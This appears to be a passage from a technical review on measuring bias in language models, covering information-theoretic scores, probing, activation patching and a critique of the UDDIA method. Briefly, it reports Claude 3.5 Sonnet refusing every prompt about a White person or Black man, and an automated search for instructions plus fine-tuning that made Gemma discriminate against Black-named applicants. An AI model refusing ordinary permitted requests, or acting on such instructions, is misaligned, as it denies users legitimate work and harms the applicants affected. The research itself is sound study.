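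Comparing scores makes more sense within a study that holds the prompts, labels and sample sizes fixed. In Wang, Brignac and colleagues' results, for example, all four models scored higher on every attribute when the prompt stated the group than when it gave a name.

### How much the wording matters

Even with a fixed method, a score can change when the researcher rewords the prompt. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested this with six open-weight models. They described a person by a physical feature, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", and another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

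For most models, such a change moved on average about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, a total variation distance of about 0.5. Gao and Kreiss loosely describe this as a change of pronoun in roughly half of the cases. By the earlier bounds, the pronoun therefore carries between 0.19 and 0.5 bits about which of two equally likely wordings the researcher used. Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive than the others, mainly because mentioning gender had little effect on it.

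Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. A model that answers "they" to every description shows no association between physical features and gender, so an obvious test can make a model look less biased than it is in ordinary use. When Gao and Kreiss added references to gender to two published bias tests, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed direction. One explanation is that text about gender bias uses pronouns differently from other text, and the models learned this difference in training. This is a simpler explanation than the models detecting that they are being tested, which Gao and Kreiss don't conclude.

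Counting the model's choices exaggerated the effect of wording compared with reading its probabilities. If a rewording lowers the probability of "he" from 51% to 49%, a program that always picks the likelier of two options goes from always choosing "he" to never choosing it. The mutual information between wording and pronoun is then a full bit when calculated from counts, but only 0.0003 bits when calculated from probabilities. Probabilities are better for detecting small changes in a model, but counts are closer to what users of that program would see.

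Stepanova and colleagues tested how much paraphrasing changes their score. They randomly split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two halves, then ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Chinese, which they describe as moderate. They also found that paraphrases further from the original wording didn't change the score more than closer ones did. They see this as a sign of robustness, but it is weak evidence because the result would be the same if small and large rewordings both changed the score a lot.

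Switching to a different kind of test can matter more than rewording. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, measured the same anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes with two tests. One compared the probabilities of a sentence about a queer person and the same sentence about someone else. The other tested whether a model would infer one sentence from another, such as "Sarah lacks moral fiber" from "Sarah is pansexual". Across 18 versions of six models, one score never explained more than 33% of the variation in the other.

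The two tests gave opposite results on whether one attempt to reduce bias had worked. After a version of BERT was trained further on news articles, its share of stereotypical results fell from 71% to 59% on the first test, where an unbiased model would score 50%, but rose from 63% to 80% on the second. Felkner and colleagues don't consider either test better in general, and found the second especially sensitive to how they calculated the score. Their models are also old and small. The largest of the nine in the full study is a version of GPT-2 with 1.6 billion parameters, so the results are a reason to use several tests but don't show how much the tests would disagree for a current model.

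### Confounding

A confounder is something other than the group that differs between the groups' prompts and also affects the text, so it can create dependence that has little to do with the group the researcher meant to study. For example, when Wang, Brignac and colleagues used names in their prompts, GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with "White" names Jewish, while it made 46% of those with "Black" names Muslim and none Jewish. The divergence between the two groups' religions was 0.65 bits. When the prompts stated the race instead, everyone in both groups was Christian and the divergence was zero.

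The names were those most specific to each ethnic group in an analysis of babies born in New York City. The most distinctively White names there were probably common in Jewish families. If so, the model was responding to the religion a name suggests, and this appears in the score as an effect of race.

Confounding can also hide dependence. Suppose a model writes positive descriptions of 80% of female teachers and 60% of male teachers, and of 40% of female engineers and 20% of male engineers. If three quarters of the prompts about women concern engineers and three quarters of those about men concern teachers, then 50% of the descriptions are positive for each gender, and the mutual information pooled across the two jobs is zero. With equal numbers of men and women in each job, the mutual information within each job would be 0.035 bits.

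Counterfactual prompts avoid this kind of imbalance. Ouyang and colleagues extend the idea by using every combination of nationality, religion, social class, parental role and child's gender in their prompts. Boys and girls then have the same mix of backgrounds, so if the analysis includes all the stories, a difference between the boys' and girls' stories must come from the word for the child or from chance.

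Even when the prompts are balanced across groups, the resulting texts may not be, because models refuse some prompts and researchers discard some outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt about a White person or a Black man, and all but one of those about an Asian woman. The remaining profiles of Black people were therefore all of women, and nearly all of those of Asian people were of men, so comparing these two groups confounds race with gender. Ouyang and colleagues' Swahili results have a similar weakness, since only 31% of Llama 3.1 8B's stories passed the language check. If the model failed more often for some backgrounds than for others, the stories that passed don't have the same mix of backgrounds as the prompts.

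Counterfactual prompts also can't separate the group from everything else that its name or label suggests. Changing "man" to "gay man" adds information about sexuality, but it also makes sexuality seem relevant to the conversation. Ghosal and colleagues checked for this by including phrases such as "straight man" and "cis man". The texts for queer identities still differed in topic from the texts for these phrases, so mentioning sexuality or gender identity doesn't explain the whole effect. But in most settings the difference was smaller than with plain "man", which suggests that the mention explains part of it.

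Finally, a balanced set of prompts differs from real use. Ouyang and colleagues' design has as many stories for Buddhist families from Saudi Arabia as for Muslim ones. This helps isolate the effect of each word in the prompt, but the average over all combinations gives rare ones far too much weight. To estimate how much the text depends on a group in practice, a researcher would have to weight the combinations by how often they occur in users' prompts.

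## Does the text show everything the model encodes?

Every measurement so far used the text a model writes or the probabilities of text it might write. While processing a prompt, a model also computes internal states. These consist of a long list of numbers for each token, which the model revises in a series of steps called layers. A researcher with access to these states can look for traces of gender or race in them. "The model encodes gender" may therefore mean that someone could recover gender from the states, or that gender changes what the model writes.

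Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found a case where a model seems to encode more than the text shows. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails and job applications in two styles. One used more hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"), which are more common in women's writing, and the other was more direct. In one experiment, each request also ended with an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name. A simple classifier identified the style from Llama-3.2-3B's internal states with 98.8% accuracy, and the gender of the name with 71.7%. The hedged style led to plainer, less formal replies, but the name had virtually no effect on any property the researchers measured.

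Two things weaken this contrast. The replies in the name experiment came from GPT-4, while the states came from a much smaller model. Also, a letter signed "Mary" reveals the gender of the name, so the whole text x carries nearly the full bit, although measured properties g, such as readability, carry almost none.

### The data processing inequality

Let c be the prompt and h all the states that the model computes while reading it. Information about the attribute reaches the text through a chain:

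a → c → h → x

The model computes h from the prompt alone, then writes x using only h and random draws that are independent of a. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes the same chain for the input and output of each layer.

The chain rule gives two ways to write what states and text together reveal about the attribute:

I(h; a) + I(x; a | h) = I(x; a) + I(h; a | x)

For someone who already knows h, the text adds nothing about a, so I(x; a | h) = 0. This leaves

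I(h; a) = I(x; a) + I(h; a | x)

The last term is the information that stays in the states and doesn't reach the text. It can't be negative, so I(x; a) ≤ I(h; a). The same argument one step earlier gives I(h; a) ≤ I(c; a). Both bounds apply the data processing inequality, which earlier limited what a decision could reveal, to the model itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it the same way to limit how much a model's answer can reveal about the correct answer to a task.

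The inequality applies to the true information in all the states. A classifier trained on one layer may detect much less than that, and even less than the text reveals. Failing to detect gender in the states therefore sets no upper bound on how much the text reveals about gender.

### Why the states usually hold the full bit

If the prompt mentions the gender, the model's internal states almost certainly preserve it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard text-generating models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token.

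The proof treats the state as a smooth function of the model's weights. For any two different prompts, the difference between their final states is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a set of weights that has probability zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore give them different states with probability one. The proof also shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't move the weights into the set where the states are equal.

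They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no identical states either. An algorithm that tries one candidate token after another recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the states of GPT-2 without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem and attributes the difficulty to the computation required, since only one answer is correct.

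For counterfactual prompts about men and women in equal numbers, I(h; a) is therefore 1 bit whether the model is biased or not. In the earlier example with three job words, the text contains 0.117 bits of this information, and the other 0.883 are only in the model's states. Even a perfectly fair model would have the whole bit in its states, because it has to use the word "woman" in the prompt to write "she" in the right places. Finding gender in the states is therefore not evidence of unfairness.

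The result also makes a score of exactly zero unlikely in an ordinary model, because two prompts that lead to different states will almost always produce at least slightly different next-token probabilities. Measuring the size of that difference is therefore more useful than testing whether it exists.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's internal states. Its cross-entropy gives a lower bound on I(h; a), just as the cross-entropy of a classifier trained on text gives one on I(x; a). In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers who want to measure this information should use the most accurate probe they can build. The usual advice had been to keep probes simple so that they couldn't learn the task by themselves.

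If every sentence produces different states in a model, the states contain exactly as much information about the protected attribute as the sentence does. They can't contain more, because they are computed from the sentence, and they can't contain less, because the sentence can be worked out from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much the sentence reveals about the attribute, and its result would be the same for every model that satisfies the assumption. This undermines the use of probes to measure what a particular model encodes.

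Real probes are imperfect, so their results vary. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of BERT, an early language model. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained, compared with 0.23 bits when the probe was given only a fixed list of numbers for each word. BERT's states also determine the word, so they can't contain less information than the list, but the information was harder for the probe to extract.

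Van Koevering and Field's probe identified writing style no better than chance from the model's initial token representations, but with 96.2% accuracy one layer later. The layer can't have added information about the prompt, so it must have put existing information into a form that a simple classifier could use.

In practice, a probe therefore measures how easily that kind of probe can recover an attribute. It does not show whether the model uses the attribute, as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out. To test that, researchers change the states and check whether the next-token probabilities change. The direction along which a probe separates two groups can be the wrong one to change, even though it is an obvious choice. Earlier research on how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years had found a direction that does alter the model's answers. Yet in *Pretty Linear Liars*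 (2026), probes trained on the same task without a penalty on large weights tended to pick up features that failed this test.

Some probes predict the model's behaviour instead of the group. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), most probes could predict from the states whether a model would choose a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown", with or without step-by-step reasoning. This is closer to measuring bias, but it isn't surprising, because the model computes its answer from such states and they must contain information about it.

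### Do internal measures predict biased output?

If internal measures predicted biased output, researchers could assess a model once instead of testing it in every application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether they do for static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. They measured bias in the vectors by, for example, how much closer male words were than female words to words about careers. They made the vectors more or less biased, used them in hundreds of systems that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and compared the systems' error rates for different groups. In most conditions, the internal measure either did not correlate with the differences in error rates or correlated negatively.

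One reason was that the two measures were not based on the same words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words for both. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on ordinary and debiased data, then measured how easily a probe could learn to extract gender from them. In the pronoun task, ease of extraction explained 82% of the variation in one output measure, compared with 25% for a measure based on distances between words. In a second task, predicting people's occupations from biographies, ease of extraction explained only 5% of the variation in one of the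 main measures.

For the occupation task, the researchers also measured the correlation between the share of women in each occupation and the gap in accuracy between women and men. Training on gender-balanced data reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, although gender remained almost as easy to extract. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final layer, which chooses the occupation, on the original data. The correlation rose to 0.70, so most of the improvement had been in that layer.

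After this retraining, ease of extraction generally predicted biased output in the occupation task better, explaining up to 57% of the variation in an output measure. But such results can depend on using the same data for both measures. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the occupation comparison with the internal measure taken from the pronoun task's dataset, that measure explained only 2.5% of the variation.

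Newer work hasn't settled the question. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak correlations after further training and others that found stronger correlations when researchers only changed the prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same measure to the original model and the prompted task, and finds that bias can carry over. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states its negative result for decisions in its title. I(h; a) itself couldn't predict any of these outcomes, because it is the same for every model that preserves its prompt.

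### Equal approvals, different states

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B for racial bias. The test used 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. When the decisions are pooled, their mutual information with race is about 0.000002 bits.

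The decisions differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. In those pairs the decision identifies the group, so the mutual information averaged over all pairs is 0.015 bits, thousands of times the pooled value. This average is hard to interpret because it includes the effects of individual names, and because counting decisions exaggerates small differences in probability, as in Gao and Kreiss's tests.

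Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups' states grew from layer to layer but nearly vanished at the last one. The researchers added multiples of this difference to the states for 32 approved applicants with White names. In layers 18 to 24, the largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into denials. The reverse change had little effect on rejected applicants with Black names. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the method didn't produce reliable results.

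Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses a racial signal that could still affect its decisions. This is possible, but the intervention was very strong. The average difference was about 1% as large as the states, and they multiplied it by as much as 40. The experiment shows that a large push in this direction changes decisions, but at its natural size the difference had almost no net effect on approvals. The control, which used differences between names from the same racial group, changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also smaller, so the push was weaker.

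### Implicit personalisation

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connect states and output more directly, using the same divergence as this measure of bias. They study implicit personalisation, in which a model changes its answers in response to hints about who the user is. They used GPT-4o to write 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a hint, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a piece of teenage slang, that the user belonged to one of nine groups defined by race, gender or age. In the other version, neutral details replaced the hints. Every conversation ended with a request for five films, and five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave the recommendations.

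To find out which layers pass on the effect, Yan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. For each layer, it takes three runs:

1. The model reads the conversation with hints, and the program saves the state at the last token.
2. The model reads the neutral conversation, which gives the next-token probabilities without hints.
3. The model reads the neutral conversation again, but the program replaces the last token's state at that layer with the saved one.

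The researchers then calculated D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of the first two runs. They used natural logarithms, so its maximum is ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing D by ln 2 gives the mutual information, in bits, between the first token of the answer and the version of the conversation, if both versions are equally likely. The score for a layer is

1 − JSD(patched, hinted) / (D + 0.005)

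with negative values set to zero. If D is 0.2 and the patched run is still 0.05 away from the run with hints, the score is 0.76. The small constant prevents extreme values when D is close to zero. The researchers also left out the 40% of conversations with the smallest D, since a swap reveals little when the two outputs are almost the same.

The study ranked the layers separately for each model and group and kept the top ten, so it doesn't identify one place where personalisation happens. Combining the sets for two attributes gave between 12 and 26 layers. The score also favours late layers. In the last layer, the swap comes after the final exchange of information between tokens, so the patched run must reproduce the output with hints and score 1. A high score therefore shows that a layer's state is enough to pass on the hint's effect, but the hint may have acted much earlier.

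In the high-divergence examples that the researchers inspected, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the divergence. Most were the beginnings of film titles associated with the group, not common function words. A high score is therefore easy to check by reading the top tokens. However, the score covers only the first token of the answer, so it can miss differences that appear later.

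For the complete lists, Yan and colleagues compared the plots of the recommended films and counted how many were associated with the group. They then checked whether recommendations changed more in conversations where the hinted and neutral states differed more. The correlation reached 0.87 for hints about Asian identity in Llama-3-8B. Hints about White identity didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and for those hints the correlation between state differences and plot changes was at most 0.34.

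Removing the direction associated with a hint tests whether that direction affects the output. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction from conversations with hints about both race and age lowered the share of race-associated films by 6 percentage points. Removing an equally large component in a random direction raised the share by about 1 point. Removal is better evidence than Tripathy and Buckmann's large additions because it takes away something already present. But the result doesn't show that the model infers the user's race. The model may simply recommend films related to the hint's topic, such as Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

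### What a low score leaves open

A low I(x; a) for whole texts limits how much any decision made from those texts alone can depend on the protected attribute, whatever the model's internal states contain. An auditor who needs only that guarantee doesn't have to look inside the model. But the guarantee covers only the prompts and settings used to measure I(x; a). For an untested prompt that names the group, the data processing inequality gives a ceiling of 1 bit, which is too high to be useful.

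Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test shows that new instructions can quickly change a low score. They had another model search for instructions that would disadvantage applicants with Black names without mentioning race. In the most successful of four runs, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names, which gives a mutual information of 0.08 bits. The two most effective sets of instructions told Gemma to consider the applicant's name, so they show what it can do when directed to the name rather than what an ordinary lender would see.

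How much the text reveals also depends on its genre. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them not to reveal it. A second model could often identify the word from a story the first model wrote. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models wrote the same few stock jokes whatever the word was, so an audit based on jokes would have missed the leak.

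Further training can also make an old score invalid. Tripathy and Buckmann produced a strong racial bias by training 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications. Training can teach a model to act on names that its states already encode, even if the original model had no hidden prejudice.

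## Can one loss reduce both toxicity and gender bias during generation?

Methods that make a language model less toxic can make it more biased. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces part of the problem to the data behind toxicity classifiers, in which the label "toxic" often coincides with African American English or with mentions of minority groups. Steering a model away from text the classifier scores as toxic therefore also steers it away from that dialect and those topics. The detoxified models became worse at predicting harmless text, especially text in African American English or about minorities, and stronger detoxification widened the gap between such text and other harmless text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes the same side effect for text by and about marginalised groups.

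UDDIA (Yang et al., ICLR 2023) is designed to reduce both toxicity and gender bias with one loss. The loss adds the estimated mutual information between gender and the next token to the same estimate for toxicity. UDDIA adjusts the language model slightly during generation, so the model doesn't need retraining.

### How UDDIA chooses a token

For each token, the method goes through these steps:

1. The model computes next-token probabilities from the prompt and the text so far.
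2. For gender, a classifier estimates what each possible token suggests, for example that "nurse" suggests a woman with a probability of 80%.
3. The program checks whether the model's probabilities lean too far towards one gender. For toxicity, it skips this check and always intervenes.
4. If it intervenes, it adds up the losses for the attributes and changes the model slightly to reduce the total.
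5. The adjusted model computes its probabilities again, and the program draws a token.

The adjustment changes only the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output and are unrelated to social bias. Most of the weights stay the same, which saves memory and helps preserve fluency.

The loss for one attribute starts from the classifier form of mutual information:

Lₜ = Σ p(xₜ) · KL[p(a | xₜ) ‖ p(a)]

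The sum runs over all tokens that could come next at position t. There was no ready-made classifier for the gender of single tokens, so Yang and colleagues built one from seed words such as "woman", "mother" and "she" and their male counterparts. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. They found the main direction v in the embeddings of each group's seed words, then compared each token's embedding e(xₜ) with both directions:

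p(a | xₜ) ∝ exp(cos(vₐ, e(xₜ)) / β)

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, and β controls how confident the classifier is. Suppose the cosine is 0.2 higher for the female direction than for the male one. With β = 0.1, the value used for gender, the classifier assigns "woman" a probability of 88%, and the KL divergence from an even prior is 0.47 bits. With β = 0.05, the probability rises to 98% and the divergence to 0.87 bits. Yang and colleagues chose β partly by how well the whole method performed, so the loss is useful as a signal for adjusting the model but not as a measurement in bits.

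The check in step 3 uses the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x)))

The program estimates a typical word distribution for each gender from the classifier and word frequencies in a large collection of text. It then measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from each. If the two distances differ by more than a threshold (0.12 for gender), it intervenes.

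The "man" and "woman" distributions from the earlier example with three job words can serve as the typical ones. If the model's distribution matches the "man" distribution, its distance is 0 from "man" and 0.29 from "woman", so the program intervenes. If it matches the mixture, the distances are 0.15 and 0.14, so the program does not intervene.

Detoxification also uses a rule called "redo" to protect fluency. The program first adjusts the top half of the model's layers (18 of 36 in GPT-2 Large). When the text is complete, the original model computes its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are. If the perplexity is too high, the program discards the text and tries again, adjusting three fewer layers. If no attempt passes, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

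### What the loss for one attribute does

The theory behind UDDIA begins with a weighted sum of two KL divergences, one for each group. Yang and colleagues use the model's own distribution as the reference, which makes the sum an upper bound on the mutual information. They interpret minimising the sum as teaching the model a mixture of the groups' distributions. Under that interpretation, the groups' distributions stay fixed, so minimising the sum can reduce only the amount by which it exceeds the mutual information, not the mutual information itself.

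The algorithm instead holds the classifier fixed and changes the model's probabilities, so Lₜ is an average of fixed penalties, one for each token. In the job-word example, the penalty is 0.28 bits for "nurse", 0.14 for "doctor" and zero for "teacher". The loss is therefore lowest when the model writes "teacher" after every prompt. If a model wrote "doctor" and "nurse" equally often whether the prompt mentioned a man or a woman, its output would reveal nothing about the prompt, but the loss would still be 0.21 bits.

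The attribute in the loss is thus the gender a word suggests, while the bias tests vary the gender in the prompt. Reducing the loss makes the text depend less on the prompt's gender only if that dependence appears in words the classifier labels as gendered. Lₜ also penalises "he" after "the man", where it is correct.

Yang and colleagues use a near-zero prior for "toxic". If that were the true prior, the mutual information would also be close to zero, whatever the model wrote. With a prior of 0.1%, it could be at most 0.011 bits. The prior therefore makes sense only as a target for the share of text that is toxic. With a target of 1%, a token has a penalty of 2.33 bits if the classifier gives it a 50% probability of being toxic, and no penalty if the probability is 1%. The target has to stay above zero, because a target of zero would give an infinite penalty to every token with any chance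 of being toxic.

### The context term

A token can suggest something different in context from what it suggests alone. Yang and colleagues therefore want to minimise I(xₜ; a | c), where c is the prompt together with the text so far. Leaving out the subscript, the exact identity is

I(x; a | c) = I(x; a) + I(a; c | x) − I(a; c)

They approximate the first term on the right with Lₜ and the second with

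L_c = Σ p(xₜ | c) · KL[p(a | xₜ, c) ‖ p(a | xₜ)]

and they drop the third. That term is the information the context already carries about the attribute. By the chain rule, the two remaining terms add up to I(a; x, c), which is what text and context together reveal.

The difference matters for prompts that name a gender. The prompt "The woman worked as" already gives the gender, so the next token adds no information about it, and I(x; a | c) is zero for every model. The sum of the two terms that UDDIA keeps is 1 bit for every model if the genders are equally likely. With a perfect classifier, neither quantity would differ between a fair model and a biased one. The actual loss can differ because its classifier measures how strongly words are associated with each gender instead of identifying the gender named in the prompt.

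L_c is an average of the tokens' KL divergences, so reducing it takes probability away from tokens whose divergence is large, which are the ones whose meaning the context changes most. Yang and colleagues also describe this effect incorrectly. They write that a token should lose more probability when its divergence is small, because the token itself then determines the attribute.

The term still helps in practice. In a test with simple prompts about men and women, removing it raised the combined score for differences in regard, sentiment and toxicity from 2.13 to 3.06, where lower is better. Perplexity also rose slightly, from 12.27 to 12.75.

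### Adding attributes together

To handle several attributes, UDDIA adds their losses. Yang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the attributes' joint mutual information with the text equals the sum of the separate values if the attributes are independent. That condition isn't enough. For two attributes,

I(x; a₁, a₂) = I(x; a₁) + I(x; a₂) + I(a₁; a₂ | x) − I(a₁; a₂)

If the two attributes are independent, only the last term disappears. They must also be independent given the text, and conditioning on the text can make independent attributes dependent.

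The simplest counterexample is x = a₁ XOR a₂, where x is 1 if exactly one of the two attributes is 1. Suppose a model calls White women and Black men "polite", and White men and Black women "rude", with all four groups equally common. The word alone reveals neither race nor gender, so its mutual information with each attribute is 0 bits. But it narrows four equally likely groups to two, so it carries 1 bit about the pair. UDDIA's sum would be zero, so minimizing it would not require changing the model.

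For independent attributes, the sum is therefore a lower bound on the joint information, so a low sum does not guarantee that the joint information is low. The error in the proof is replacing the uncertainty about an attribute given the text and the other attributes with the uncertainty given the text alone, which can be larger. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a term for attributes that depend on each other, I(a₁; a₂ | x), but the same term is also missing for independent attributes. Adding it requires another classifier, and they left this for future work.

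This problem does not arise for gender and toxicity, the main pair in their experiments, if the toxicity label depends only on the text. Given the text, the gender in the prompt then adds no information about toxicity, so I(a₁; a₂ | x) is zero. The sum exceeds the joint mutual information by I(a₁; a₂), which measures how much toxicity differs between the genders, so it is a valid upper bound. The XOR case is a risk for combinations such as gender and race, where the prompt sets both attributes.

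### Detoxification with an earlier method's loss

For toxicity, UDDIA in practice uses the classifier and loss of PPLM instead of the mutual information loss. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM as a method for steering a model towards or away from a topic, sentiment or other attribute.

PPLM trains a small classifier on the model's internal states, averaged over the tokens so far. Before generating each new token, it adjusts the stored states from earlier tokens, usually in 3 to 10 small steps, so that the classifier gives the desired attribute a higher probability. Following the classifier alone soon produces unnatural text, so PPLM also penalises the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged next-token distributions. It then combines the two distributions with a weighted geometric mean, giving the changed one a weight γ of 0.8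 to 0.95.

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on comments labelled for toxicity and moved the states in the non-toxic direction. With prompts designed to provoke racist text from GPT-2, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With single-word prompts, the share fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks".

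UDDIA takes one step per token, changes bias terms instead of stored states, and omits the KL penalty. Yang and colleagues argue that a step that reduces PPLM's loss also reduces their own context term, under two conditions:

- The classifier gives the token a toxic probability of at least p₀, both alone and in context.
- The gradients of the toxicity loss and the language-modelling loss point in sufficiently opposite directions, so that improving one makes the other worse.

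The argument has two gaps. How strongly the gradients must conflict depends on a factor that, for p₀ = 0.5, is 0.28 in the theorem but 1.72 in its proof. The proof also requires the logarithm of the ratio between the two toxic probabilities to be at least −2 ln p₀, but both probabilities lie between p₀ and 1, so the logarithm is at most −ln p₀. The argument therefore doesn't prove that the two losses agree, and the toxicity half of UDDIA is better understood as a lighter version of PPLM with a fluency check.

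### Separate tests on GPT-2

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which was already three years old. For gender bias, they used the smallest version, with 20 simple prompts such as "The woman had a job as" and 1,000 more varied ones. They compared UDDIA with three other methods that work during generation:

- Trigger searches for a string of tokens that reduces bias when it comes before the prompt.
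- SelfDe has the model read a second prompt that encourages bias, then lowers the probability of tokens that this prompt favours.
- A-INLP, by Liang and colleagues, removes the component associated with gender when the model computes its next-token probabilities.

UDDIA reduced the difference in regard between the genders from 3.74 to 2.28 points and the difference in sentiment from 2.84 to 1.45, more than any other method did. Three people rated 200 texts per model without knowing which model wrote them. With UDDIA, the average bias rating fell from 3.60 to 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the fluency rating fell from 4.03 to 3.82. A-INLP reduced bias almost as much, to 3.04, but its fluency rating was only 2.03.

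The results were less consistent elsewhere. On the varied prompts, the gender difference in toxicity rose from 0.42 to 1.16 points. For race, Trigger reduced the differences in regard and sentiment more than UDDIA did. The reduction in bias also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2.

Some of the improvement may come from continuations that contradict the gender given in the prompt. After "The man worked as", UDDIA's model generated "a waitress at a bar" and, later in the same sentence, "she said". Yang and colleagues classify this example as anti-stereotypical.

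The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 Large and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The model continued each prompt 25 times. The main measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic according to Perspective API, an online service that scores comments. It was 52.0% for the original model and 17.2% to 18.9% with UDDIA's toxicity loss alone, depending on the fluency threshold. The best competing method, DExperts, combines GPT-2 with one model trained on toxic text and another trained on non-toxic text. It reached 12.8%, but its text was less fluent. UDDIA with both losses reached 6.5%.

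With the stricter fluency threshold, perplexity was 22.64, slightly lower than the 25.45 for unmodified GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the toxicity classifier also guides the model towards more natural sentences. Selection is a simpler explanation, because the redo rule discards texts with high perplexity, whereas unmodified GPT-2's first output was always kept. In a smaller test, perplexity was 22.40 with the rule and 47.08 without it, while toxicity was almost the same.

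Perplexity on human-written text shows more damage. On Wikipedia articles, it rose from 23 for GPT-2 Large to 1,580 with UDDIA, whose redo rule can't help when the model isn't generating the text. DExperts did far worse, at 45,707. Although UDDIA's output was readable, the adjusted model predicted ordinary text very poorly.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored UDDIA's texts with a newer version of Perspective API. The average toxicity of the worst continuation for each prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. This makes comparisons with the competing methods unreliable, because Yang and colleagues had copied those methods' scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods' texts, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to most of the others than it had before.

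According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026. Researchers will be unable to repeat the scoring after that.

### Gender and toxicity together

The joint test used 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that contained a gendered word. Yang and colleagues made a second version of each prompt by swapping the gender, for example by replacing "she" with "he". They write that the joint method combines the gender check with the redo rule, but in their list of settings they write that it follows the toxicity procedure, which intervenes at every token.

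| Method | Toxicity probability | Reported toxicity gap | Difference in regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 20.6 | 0.81 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 20.0 | 0.87 |
| UDDIA, gender loss only | 40.0% | 30.9 | 0.56 |
| UDDIA, toxicity loss only | 28.3% | 24.6 | 1.14 |
| UDDIA, both losses | 10.0% | 15.4 | 0.24 |

UDDIA had the lowest toxicity and the smallest differences in the table when it used both losses. The toxicity loss alone increased the difference in regard, and the gender loss alone increased the toxicity gap by about half. This seems to support treating toxicity and bias together. The joint method was slower, taking 0.70 seconds per token compared with 0.05 for the original model.

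But the reported gap may be the share of prompt pairs in which only one prompt, whichever it was, led to toxic text. It is probably not the difference between the toxicity rates for men and women, because the reported gap doesn't match the difference in rates in a similar test with 2,019 pairs of prompts, one in standard American English and one in African American English. The original model's toxicity probabilities in that test were 73.5% and 83.9%, which are 10.4 points apart, but the reported gap is 23.3.

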